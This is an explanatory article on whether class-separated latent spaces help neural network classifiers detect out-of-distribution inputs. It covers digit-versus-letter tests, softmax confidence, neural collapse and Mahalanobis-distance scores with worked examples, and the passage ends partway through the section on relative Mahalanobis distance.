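# Do class-separated latent spaces help neural networks recognise out-of-distribution inputs?

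## What happens when a digit classifier is shown letters?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different source than a machine learning system's training data. This is important for classifiers because they sort every input into a fixed list of classes. A classifier for handwritten digits returns one of the ten digits even when it is shown a letter, a photograph of a frog or random noise. The answer alone may give little sign that anything is wrong, so some researchers look at the activations of the network's hidden layers. If the activations for each known class form a tight cluster, well apart from the other clusters, then the activations for an unfamiliar input might fall into the empty space between them, where a detector could find them. A digit classifier is a simple place to start testing whether this happens.

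### Digits and letters

The usual source of digits is MNIST (Modified National Institute of Standards and Technology). *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research* (Deng, 2012) describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images from the same distribution. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, with a digit of standard size at its centre. The task is easy by the standards of the field, and Deng reports an error rate of 0.27% for the best system of the time. A network that classifies a letter as a digit may therefore still have learned to recognise digits.

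The letters come from notMNIST, a dataset similar to MNIST that Yaroslav Bulatov (2011) described on the blog yaroslavvb. Bulatov extracted the ten letters A to J from publicly available fonts. About 19,000 of the images were cleaned by hand, and another 500,000 were not. Bulatov offered the set as a harder classification task than MNIST. A method that classified 98% of MNIST correctly got about 89% of notMNIST right. Researchers in OOD detection instead train a network on MNIST alone and then feed it notMNIST, whose images have the same 784 pixels and so fit the network's input unchanged.

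### From pixels to ten probabilities

A digit classifier applies the same arithmetic to a letter as to a digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained one such classifier on MNIST, with three layers of 256 neurons each. If its input is a bold capital J from notMNIST, each neuron in the first layer multiplies the image's 784 pixel values by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function that leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The second layer does the same with the 256 outputs of the first, and the third with the outputs of the second. The third layer's outputs are a list of 256 numbers, the J's features.

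The output layer then compares the features with each of the ten classes. In the notation of Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, the features form a vector z, each class k has a weight vector wₖ, and the product ℓₖ = wₖ · z is the logit of that class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the ten logits into ten probabilities:

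pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / (exp(ℓ₀) + exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ₉))

The largest of the ten probabilities is the softmax confidence, and its class is the network's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the J gets a logit of 6 for the digit 3, a logit of 3 for the digit 5, and 0 for the other eight. The exponentials are about 403, about 20, and 1 for each of the other eight, which add up to about 431. Dividing each exponential by this sum, the network labels the J a 3 with 93% confidence and gives just under 5% to the digit 5 and about a quarter of a percent to each remaining digit.

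The classifier has only ten classes and their probabilities must sum to one, so any probability one digit loses goes to the others. The softmax function also responds only to the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the example makes all ten negative but leaves the probabilities unchanged. An image can therefore match every digit poorly and still be classified as a 3 with 93% confidence, because it matches the other digits even worse.

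The closest softmax output to "none of these" is a tie, with 10% for each digit. But a tie is also the right output for a smudged image that could be any digit, so it is ambiguous. Ties are also rare because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, the exponential function grows so fast that small additions to the logits can change the output a great deal. In the invented example, halving all the logits lowers the confidence from 93% to 62%, which is still far above 10%.

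Training doesn't push the network towards a tie on letters either. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It falls as that probability rises, and every training image has a correct class among the ten. The network's output for a J is a by-product of weights that were adjusted for digits. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for one common family of networks, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves far from the training data in almost any direction.

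An obvious remedy is to add an eleventh class, "none", for images that are not digits. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, describe three difficulties with this. Someone has to decide what "none" includes, a finite set of training examples has to represent everything that is not a digit, and the model may need to be much larger to represent such a varied class. They allow that the approach might work acceptably for small problems such as character recognition. However, when they trained classifiers to tell one dataset from another, the classifiers did so almost perfectly but averaged 68% accuracy when images from a third dataset replaced those from the second, where guessing would give 50%.

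Shafaei and colleagues also tried dropping the rule that the probabilities sum to one, by training networks with a separate yes-or-no output for each class so that all outputs could be low at once. On average, this made OOD detection worse. The sum-to-one rule explains why a digit network must classify a J as a digit, but it does not fully explain why the network so often does so with high confidence.

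### Which inputs count as unfamiliar?

An in-distribution (ID) input, such as an MNIST test digit, comes from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or unfamiliar input, comes from a different one, and it can differ from the training data in more than one way. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from training, such as the letter J. Under covariate shift, the class is known but its appearance has changed, as when the digit 3 appears in a photograph of a house number.

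Strictly speaking, the house number is also an OOD input, but a user who wants digits read would prefer the network to read it rather than reject it. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore argue that a detector should tolerate covariate shift and react to semantic shift. In their tests of a network trained on MNIST, they count the digits of USPS (9,298 images from the postal service) and SVHN (26,032 street-view house numbers) as known inputs, but not letters.

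Researchers also grade unfamiliar inputs by difficulty, from near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, to far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for comparing detectors, classifies a dataset as near-OOD if it has only semantic shift (different classes) and as far-OOD if it also has obvious covariate shift (a different appearance). For MNIST, it lists notMNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, as near-OOD because both share MNIST's style of background. It lists photographs of objects, scenes and textures as far-OOD.

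The grading is useful but rough. A shirt looks little like a 7, and a printed letter differs from a handwritten digit in more than its class, so "only semantic shift" understates how much either dataset differs from the digits. The later version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), acknowledges that the line between near and far is hard to draw by class labels for ImageNet, a photograph collection whose 1,000 classes are already very varied. It also reports that detectors often score much better on the far group than on the near group, so the two groups do differ in difficulty, even without a sharp definition to separate them.

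### How to grade a detector

A detector gives each input an OOD score, higher for inputs that look less familiar, and rejects those above some threshold. The simplest score is one minus the softmax confidence. The quality of such a score depends on how it orders the inputs, which a small invented test can illustrate. Twenty digits and five letters go through a digit network, with these confidences:

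| Images | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|
| 18 digits | 98% or more |
| 2 digits | 90%, 70% |
| 5 letters | 97%, 95%, 92%, 85%, 60% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Chance gives 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%. Pairing each of the five letters with each of the 20 digits gives 100 pairs, and the input classified with lower confidence in a pair gets the higher OOD score. The three letters classified most confidently each have lower confidence than 18 of the digits, the letter at 85% has lower confidence than 19, and the letter at 60% has lower confidence than all 20. The letter gets the higher OOD score in 3 × 18 + 19 + 20 = 93 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 93%.

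FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. To accept 19 of the 20 digits, the detector must accept every input with a confidence of 90% or more. That includes three of the five letters, so the FPR95 is 60%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still accept most of the letters at a threshold that a user might well choose.

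The classifier gives the letters in this test an average confidence of 86%, but the AUROC depends only on how the inputs rank by confidence. If all five letters had scored 97% and all twenty digits 98% or more, the letters' average confidence would have been higher, yet the AUROC would have been 100%. High confidence on an unfamiliar input is a serious fault if someone reads it as the probability of being right, but it harms detection only where it reaches the level that digits get.

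Dietterich's slides define the measure corresponding to FPR95 the other way round. They set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then count the false alarms on known ones. In the invented test, this means catching all five letters and wrongly rejecting two of the twenty digits, or 10%. The same detector on the same images scores 60% under one convention and 10% under the other, so published figures are comparable only if they use the same convention. AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are in practice. If one image in a thousand is a letter, a threshold that accepts 95% of digits rejects about fifty digits for every letter present.

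### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel were the first to set out this kind of test systematically for deep networks. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with turning existing datasets into a supply of unfamiliar inputs. Their detector was softmax confidence itself, with no further training. The MNIST network misclassified 1.69% of the test digits, and they then fed it images of five other kinds:

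| Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| notMNIST letters | 92% | 85% |
| Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, in black and white | 87% | 95% |
| Omniglot handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |

The 91% on Gaussian noise became a well-known illustration of overconfidence, since the network assigned images with no strokes or shape to a digit with high average confidence. But its confidence on real digits was usually even higher. The AUROC of 90% means that a randomly chosen noise image had lower confidence than a randomly chosen digit nine times in ten.

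Letters from notMNIST were the hardest of the five to detect. The network's mean confidence on them was 92%, higher than its 86% mean on digits it misclassified. The AUROC was 85%, which is well above chance, but many letters still scored like digits. Yang and colleagues later tested the same score on a small convolutional network and got a similar AUROC of 89%. Their FPR95 was 43%, meaning that a threshold that accepts 95% of digits also accepts 43% of letters.

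Two of Hendrycks and Gimpel's other experiments show more clearly that the mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs does not determine how well a detector can tell them from familiar ones. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and gave both Gaussian noise. Mean confidence on the noise was 77% for both networks, but the AUROC was 97% for the CIFAR-10 network and 88% for the CIFAR-100 network. The difference must come from how the confidences were distributed, on the noise or on the familiar photographs. The CIFAR-100 network was plausibly less confident on its own photographs, since it misclassified about 21% of them, against 5% for the CIFAR-10 network.

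Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the method as a starting point that others should surpass. The 2021 survey still called it nontrivial to beat, and it remains a standard comparison. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), for example, includes it in a table of detectors for CIFAR-100 classifiers, where it averages an AUROC of 77% over six unfamiliar datasets.

### Two weaknesses of the example

Some letters look almost identical to digits. A capital I in a plain font is a vertical bar, and so are many handwritten 1s. A network that labels the bar a 1 has classified its shape correctly, and no detector could do better from the pixels alone. The letter O, which resembles 0, is not in notMNIST, which covers only A to J, but it is in datasets that cover the whole alphabet. *EMNIST* (2017), which extends MNIST to handwritten letters, reports that confusion between letters and digits plagued its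 mixed datasets, and it offers a letters-only set partly for that reason.

The overlap limits how well a detector can score. Suppose one letter in ten were an I that looked identical to a 1, and the detector ranked these no better than chance. Even if it ordered every other letter perfectly, its AUROC would be 95%. Some of the shortfall from 100% may therefore be due to the choice of test images and not the detector. It is hard to say how much, because fonts differ and many give the I serifs that a handwritten 1 lacks.

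The other weakness has the opposite effect, and the evidence suggests it is more serious. Printed letters differ from handwriting in stroke thickness and in how much of the square they fill. A detector can use these differences to flag a letter without identifying it as a new class. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately crude score. From the first layer of their network, whose filters respond to simple local patterns, they kept only the mean and standard deviation of each filter's response over the whole image. These statistics discard where each response occurred and so keep little of the letter's shape. The score measured how well they fit those of the training digits. On notMNIST, it achieved an AUROC of 99.8% and an FPR95 below 1%, far better than softmax confidence.

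Hendrycks and Gimpel had obtained a similar result without remarking on this implication. They attached an extra module to a digit network and trained it to distinguish clean digits from blurred, rotated or noisy ones. A blurred 3 is still a 3, so the module's training included no new classes. It still reached an AUROC of 100% on notMNIST, compared with 87% for the same network's softmax confidence. Shafaei and colleagues found, more generally, that differences in low-level statistics are much easier to detect than differences in concept. On small images, a detector that compared raw pixels with the nearest training images matched or outperformed the more elaborate methods.

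Yang and colleagues made appearance a less reliable clue by adding the USPS and SVHN digits to the inputs that the detector should accept. The AUROC of softmax confidence on notMNIST fell from 89% to 33%, which is below chance and means that the letters tended to get higher confidence than the digits. The AUROC of the first-layer averages fell from nearly 100% to about 70% over notMNIST and FashionMNIST together. The test is severe because house-number photographs make up more than half of the enlarged set of digits. A network trained only on MNIST probably misreads many of them, so some of its low confidence is justified. Even so, a near-perfect score on the original test is weak evidence that a detector can recognise a new class.

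Not every detector seems to take the shortcut. Softmax confidence did better on Omniglot's handwritten characters than on notMNIST's printed ones, so the printed look evidently gave it little help. Comparing scores can still mislead, because a new score that beats softmax confidence on notMNIST may be responding to the new class or only to the typeface.

Dietterich recommends avoiding the shortcut by splitting a single dataset. The network trains on the digits 1 to 5 and is then tested on all ten, so the known and unknown classes share the same collection methods and the same kind of image. In Dietterich's judgement this is closer to real use, since a system that reads postal codes is unlikely to suddenly receive pictures of clothing, but tests across datasets are more convenient because a researcher can download a trained network and test it immediately. The split does not remove the problem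 of lookalikes, because a hurried 7 can be mistaken for a 1 as easily as a capital I can.

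## What is a class-separated latent space, and why does training produce one?

The digit network turns each image into 256 features, which are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space called the latent space, or feature space. Every hidden layer has a latent space, but the last hidden layer's matters most here because the network computes the ten logits from that layer's features alone. Each digit's images form a cloud of points in this space. The space is class-separated if the clouds are far apart relative to their width.

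### Measuring the clusters

Class separation depends on two averages. Let z be the feature vector of a training image, μ_c the mean feature vector of its class c, and μ the mean of all the class means. The within-class covariance describes how images scatter around their own class mean, and the between-class covariance describes how the class means scatter around the overall mean:

Σ_W = average over images of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ

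Σ_B = average over classes of (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ

Both are matrices, with the variance of each feature on the diagonal. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, combine them into a single ratio, NC1, for a network with K classes:

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / K

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that exists even when the class means do not differ in some directions. It gives those directions zero weight. A lower NC1 means tighter clusters relative to the distances between them.

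An invented network with two features and two classes shows how the ratio behaves:

| Digit | Features of its four images | Class mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 2), (1, −2), (3, 2), (3, −2) | (2, 0) |
| 5 | (7, 2), (7, −2), (9, 2), (9, −2) | (8, 0) |

Along the first feature, every image lies 1 away from its class mean, and each class mean lies 3 away from the overall mean of 5, so the within-class variance is 1 and the between-class variance is 9. Along the second feature, the within-class variance is 4 and the between-class variance is zero, so the pseudoinverse gives it zero weight. NC1 is (1/9)/2, or about 0.056. If more training reduced each image's distance from its class mean along the first feature to 0.1, NC1 would fall to about 0.0006. Multiplying all the features by ten would not change NC1, because both variances would grow a hundredfold.

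The images in this example still differ widely along the second feature, but NC1 does not reflect this. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, use a simpler ratio that does. It divides the average squared distance from an image to its class mean by the average squared distance from a class mean to the overall mean. Here it is 5/9, or 0.56, ten times the value of NC1. So a network can have an NC1 near zero while its familiar inputs still spread out in directions that do not distinguish the classes, and an unfamiliar input might differ from them in just those directions.

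### Why training goes on separating the classes

A network that classifies every training image correctly has not finished reducing its loss. Suppose the correct digit's logit exceeds each of the other nine by a margin m. The softmax probability of the correct digit is then 1/(1 + 9e⁻ᵐ), and the cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of 1 + 9e⁻ᵐ:

| Margin m | Probability of the correct digit | Loss |
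|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 0.370 |
| 6 | 97.8% | 0.022 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The predicted class is correct in all three rows, but the loss keeps falling and never reaches zero. A logit is the dot product of a class's weights and the features, so doubling an image's features doubles its margin (ignoring any constant terms in the output layer). Training can therefore lower the loss by moving each cluster further from the origin in its own direction.

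The same curve explains why the clusters tighten. Two images with margins of 3 and 9 have an average loss of 0.186. Two images with margins of 6 have an average loss of 0.022, about an eighth as much, although the average margin is the same. Nearly all of the loss in the uneven pair comes from the image with the smaller margin, so the weight updates mostly move that image, bringing its margin closer to those of the rest of its class. A similar argument applies to whole classes. If the 3s and 5s lie closer together than other pairs of digits, their images have the smallest margins and account for most of the loss, so training pushes those two clusters apart.

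This accounts only for scatter that changes the logits. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, acts on the rest. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *HEADS COLLAPSE, FEATURES STAY*, show by an approximate argument that, late in training, the loss no longer changes the part of a feature vector that doesn't affect the logits, while weight decay multiplies that part by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The shrinkage can be very slow. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the values they used for one of their networks, that part would take about 69,000 steps to halve.

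Theorists have tried to prove that tight, evenly spaced clusters minimise the training loss. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) analyse a simplified model that treats the features as free variables, as if the earlier layers could place any image anywhere. In this model, the features form exactly these clusters when the loss is at its minimum. They also trained real networks with three optimisation algorithms, and all three produced the clusters, which suggests that the clusters come from the loss rather than from a particular algorithm.

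A model with free features leaves out the images. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) includes the data for one kind of network and proves that NC1 approximately holds wherever both the loss and its gradient are small. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) extends the optimality result to two widely used architectures. But a proof that an arrangement is optimal does not guarantee that a given training run will reach it.

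### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues gave the name neural collapse to what they measured in the terminal phase of training, which begins when the training error reaches zero and continues while the loss keeps falling. They describe four trends:

1. **NC1, variability collapse.** The features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. **NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame.** Measured from the overall mean, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
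3. **NC3, self-duality.** The output layer's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. **NC4, nearest class mean.** The network comes to choose the class whose mean is closest to the features.

The name of the frame is forbidding, but its angle follows from one line of algebra. Draw an arrow of length 1 from the overall mean towards each of the K class means. If the class means are equally far from the overall mean, the arrows must add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is K, from each arrow multiplied by itself, plus the cosine of the shared angle for each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs. Setting this to zero gives

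cos θ = −1/(K − 1)

No arrangement can make all the angles wider, because the squared length of the sum would then be negative.

With three classes the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120°. The class means are the corners of an equilateral triangle, for example at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With ten classes the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is only slightly more than a right angle:

| Classes | Cosine | Angle | Distance between class means, if each is 1 from the centre | Dimensions needed |
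|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° | 1.73 | 2 |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° | 1.49 | 9 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.1° | 1.41 | 999 |

A fully collapsed digit network would thus use nine of its 256 dimensions to tell the digits apart. The class means would be identical in the other 247.

The two remaining properties link the clusters to the network's answers. If each weight vector points along its class mean, an image at the mean of the 3s gets a positive logit for 3 and a negative logit one-ninth as large for every other digit. Because the class means are equally far from the centre, the class with the largest product of weights and features is the one with the nearest mean.

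### How closely real networks approach it

Papyan and colleagues found all four trends in three network architectures on seven datasets, including MNIST. Later work mostly confirms them, with exceptions. Hui and colleagues saw the training features collapse in many settings, but the within-class spread of VGG networks, an older design, did not become negligible on two photograph datasets. They also point out that networks trained for less than one pass through their data do not collapse, because they never fit the training set closely enough. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) report in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that the degree of collapse also varies between layers. In earlier layers, it depends heavily on properties of the training data such as the number of classes and the image resolution.

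The full frame is impossible when a network has too few feature dimensions for its number of classes. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, give the example of ViT-B, a transformer-based image classifier with 768 features, when the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would need 999 dimensions. They add that perfect collapse is rare in practice, and their analysis keeps the frame for the class means but lets the features of each class spread within a fixed radius of their mean. It is more accurate to treat collapse as a matter of degree, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) does by computing eight measures of it for each network.

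For OOD detection, the more important gap is between training images and new images of the same classes. When Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10, the training features collapsed but the test features did not. The discoverers of neural collapse, interviewed about their follow-up work in AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), said they did observe collapse on test data, but at a much slower rate. The two findings are compatible if the test clusters tighten for a while without ever shrinking to points, because Hui and colleagues count only shrinkage to points as collapse. Either way, a detector has to accept new images of the same classes as well as the training images, so the clusters that matter to it are wider than the training clusters. Tight training clusters also don't guarantee accuracy. Kothapalli's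 theory review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), describes networks that all collapsed on their training data but differed in test performance.

### Where does an unseen class land?

Lanzillotta and colleagues state that the definitions of these four properties apply only to training data, and Hui and colleagues note that one could build a network that collapses perfectly in training and behaves randomly on everything else. The features of a letter J could therefore lie at the centre of the frame, equally far from all ten digits, in one of the 247 unused dimensions, or right on the mean of the 3s. The last case is an example of feature collapse, which is different from neural collapse, and no score computed from those features could then distinguish the J from a 3.

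Researchers disagree about how collapse affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Harun and colleagues report that layers with stronger collapse detect them better, whereas *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the same compression makes networks miss some simple unfamiliar patterns. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, explain why collapse might help. Training moves familiar features outwards and into line with the class weights, but nothing in the loss does this for unseen classes, so their features should stay closer to the origin and match no class's weights well. They tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with street-view house numbers as the unfamiliar images. By epoch 50, well before full collapse, the familiar test images were already better aligned with the weights of their predicted class, and a detector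 based on alignment and distance from the origin reached an AUROC of 94%, against 91% for softmax confidence. The reasoning is plausible but incomplete, because an unfamiliar input can contain features the network has learned to respond to, such as the strokes in a J.

A more specific proposal comes from Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, who suggest a fifth property of neural collapse. NC5, or ID/OOD orthogonality, holds that as training continues, the mean feature vector of the unfamiliar data becomes perpendicular to the mean of every known class:

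(μ_c · μ_OOD) / (‖μ_c‖ ‖μ_OOD‖) → 0 for every class c

The left-hand side is the cosine of the angle between the two means. Ben Ammar and colleagues averaged its absolute value over the classes at intervals during training, for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and the house numbers as unfamiliar data. The average became low in every case, and much lower for the transformer. Pretraining on a far larger collection of photographs may explain part of the gap, since the value was slightly higher when they trained a transformer without it. Another possible reason is that a ResNet-18's features cannot be negative, so two of its feature vectors are exactly perpendicular only if no feature is active in both.

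The measurement is an average over a whole unfamiliar dataset, and Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that a property of the mean does not carry over to each image. Their own detection results suggest how far individual images depart from it. They scored each image by the share of its feature vector's length that lies in the main directions of the training features, which should be close to zero if the vector is perpendicular to all the classes. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this score had an AUROC of 87% on CIFAR-100, only slightly better than the 85% of softmax confidence. With the two datasets swapped, it did worse than softmax confidence, at 70% against 75%.

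These figures are also somewhat inflated, because Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of main directions separately for each unfamiliar dataset to get the best result. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best choices were 130 and 250 directions. A perfect frame for ten classes has only nine dimensions, so the score evidently used much more than the frame.

Lanzillotta and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 in ten sessions of ten new classes each, and measured the average features of each class outside the current session. Without replay of old images, these averages had almost no component in the space spanned by the means of the current classes, whether the network had learned and forgotten the class or had never seen it.

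They define an OOD class as one whose average feature vector is perpendicular to every centred class mean, which is a training class's mean measured from the overall mean. They then prove that, under neural collapse and with no constant terms in the output layer, a class is OOD in this sense exactly when the network's average output for it is uniform. By NC3, each training class's weights are a multiple of its centred mean, so its average logit is a multiple of the dot product of that centred mean and the average features. If the average features are perpendicular to all the centred means, every average logit is zero, and the softmax of ten zeros is 10% for each digit. Conversely, the centred means add up to zero, so the average logits do too. If the average logits are all equal, they must therefore all be zero, which makes the average features perpendicular to every centred mean.

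It is tempting to conclude that a collapsed network is unsure about unseen classes. But the proof concerns the average of the logits, and confident predictions can cancel out. Take a collapsed network with three known classes, A, B and C, and suppose that a third of the images from an unseen class land exactly on each class mean:

| Images of the unseen class | Logits for A, B, C | Softmax confidence |
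|---|---|---|
| A third, on the mean of A | 6, −3, −3 | 99.98% |
| A third, on the mean of B | −3, 6, −3 | 99.98% |
| A third, on the mean of C | −3, −3, 6 | 99.98% |
| Average logits | 0, 0, 0 | 33.3% |

The class fits the definition of OOD exactly, yet the network is almost certain about every image in it, and each image has the same features as a typical member of a known class. If all the images had landed at the centre of the triangle instead, every prediction would have been a three-way tie. The average logits would have been the same, so the proposition can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

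Lanzillotta and colleagues also have a result on how unfamiliar features spread around their average. With weight decay, the average features of an OOD class shrink towards the origin as training continues, but the variance around that average does not have to shrink. One part of the variance scales with the squared length of the class means, provided that the unfamiliar images keep the same pattern of positions relative to those means. The theorem assumes this condition without proving it. If it holds and the known clusters move outwards, the unfamiliar features spread outwards in proportion, and their logits grow. Longer training could then make the network more confident about individual unfamiliar images even while its average output for their class stays uniform.

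## How does a distance-based score turn separation into a warning?

A distance-based score measures how far an input lies from the training features in latent space. The detector rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Scores differ in how they summarise the training features, so two scores can lead to different decisions about the same unfamiliar input.

### Three unfamiliar images

An invented network with two features and two classes, 3s and 5s, is enough to compare them. The 3s have mean (4, 0) and the 5s have mean (−4, 0). In both classes the first feature has variance 1, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are independent, so the within-class covariance Σ_W is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.25. Three unfamiliar images have their features at points A (4, 6), B (3.5, 0.2) and C (0, 0).

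With two classes, softmax confidence depends only on the log-odds, which are the logit for 3 minus the logit for 5. In this network the log-odds are 8 times the first feature. They are 32 for A and 28 for B, so the network labels both images a 3 with practically 100% confidence. For C they are 0, so each class gets 50%. About 95% of real 3s have log-odds above 19, so a softmax threshold at that level accepts A and B and rejects only C.

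A is an extrapolation error, because the network makes a confident prediction on features far from every training cluster but deep inside one class's decision region. B is feature overlap, because its features lie among those of ordinary 3s.

### Mahalanobis distance

The standard score of this kind comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It needs no retraining:

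1. Run the training images through the finished network and record their features.
2. Compute the mean μ_c of each class and a single within-class covariance Σ_W for all classes together, the same matrix that appears in NC1.
3. For a new input with features z, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean.
4. Use the smallest of these as the OOD score.

D_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

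OOD score = min over classes of D_c(z)

The inverse covariance measures each difference relative to the spread of the training features. In the example, it divides the squared difference by 1 along the first feature and by 0.25 along the second, so a step along the second feature counts four times as much as an equal step along the first.

| Point | Log-odds | Squared distance to the 3s | Squared distance to the 5s |
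|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 6) | 32 | 144 | 208 |
| B (3.5, 0.2) | 28 | 0.41 | 56.41 |
| C (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with the same covariance. If so, the squared distance from a familiar input to its own class mean follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. With two features, 95% of familiar inputs have a squared distance below 5.99. With 5.99 as the threshold, the detector rejects A and C and accepts B.

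The algebra shows why distance reveals A while softmax confidence does not. Multiplying out the formula gives

D_c(z) = zᵀΣ_W⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ_W⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ_W⁻¹μ_c

The term zᵀΣ_W⁻¹z is the same for every class. Lee and colleagues show that it cancels when the Gaussian densities are converted into class probabilities, leaving exactly a softmax layer with weights Σ_W⁻¹μ_c. In the example these weights are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), so the log-odds are 8 times the first feature. With equally common classes, the log-odds are also half the gap between the two squared distances, which for A is (208 − 144)/2 = 32. Softmax confidence depends on this gap, whereas the Mahalanobis score depends on the smaller distance. Softmax is therefore confident about A, which is much further from the 5s than from the other class, even though A is far from both.

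This derivation shows that Gaussian clusters lead to a softmax layer, but the converse does not hold, so a trained softmax network need not have Gaussian features. In support of the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues report that choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as using the network's own output. But that mostly tests the boundaries between classes. A detector depends on the outer region of each cluster, where the assumption could fail without affecting accuracy.

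It does fail in some networks. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that Gaussian features with about a thousand dimensions should all have similar lengths. In a SwinV2 image classifier, the lengths varied far more, both between classes and within them. The covariance also differed between classes much more than in a vision transformer for which the Mahalanobis score worked well.

A chi-square table is therefore a poor way to set a real threshold. Researchers usually score a set of familiar images and set the threshold so that 95% of them pass. This requires no unfamiliar images, but the familiar ones should be held out from training, because the features of training images are often more tightly clustered than those of new images.

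Lee and colleagues tested the score on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with street-view house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The score on the last layer reached an AUROC of 94%, compared with 90% for softmax confidence. They raised the AUROC to 99% by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the distance, which separated familiar from unfamiliar images better, and by taking a weighted sum of the scores from several layers.

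However, they had tuned the size of the shift and the layer weights on a sample of the house-number images. When they tuned them on deliberately perturbed CIFAR-10 images instead, the AUROC was 95.5%, and the FPR95 rose from about 4% to 24%. The basic distance can be computed without any unfamiliar data, but the best published results for it used some of that data for tuning.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

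The squared distance is a sum with one term for each independent direction in latent space, and each term is about 1 for a familiar input. With hundreds of directions, ordinary variation can hide a real difference in a few of them. Suppose the example network had 254 more features in which familiar and unfamiliar images vary alike. The 95% threshold for all 256 features is about 294. Images like C would have an average squared distance of 16 + 254 = 270, and only about one in seven would exceed the threshold.

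Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. Unfamiliar images lay further out in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions they looked like familiar images, and those directions made up much of the total. The remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and to subtract the distance to it:

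D₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

OOD score = min over classes of [D_c(z) − D₀(z)]

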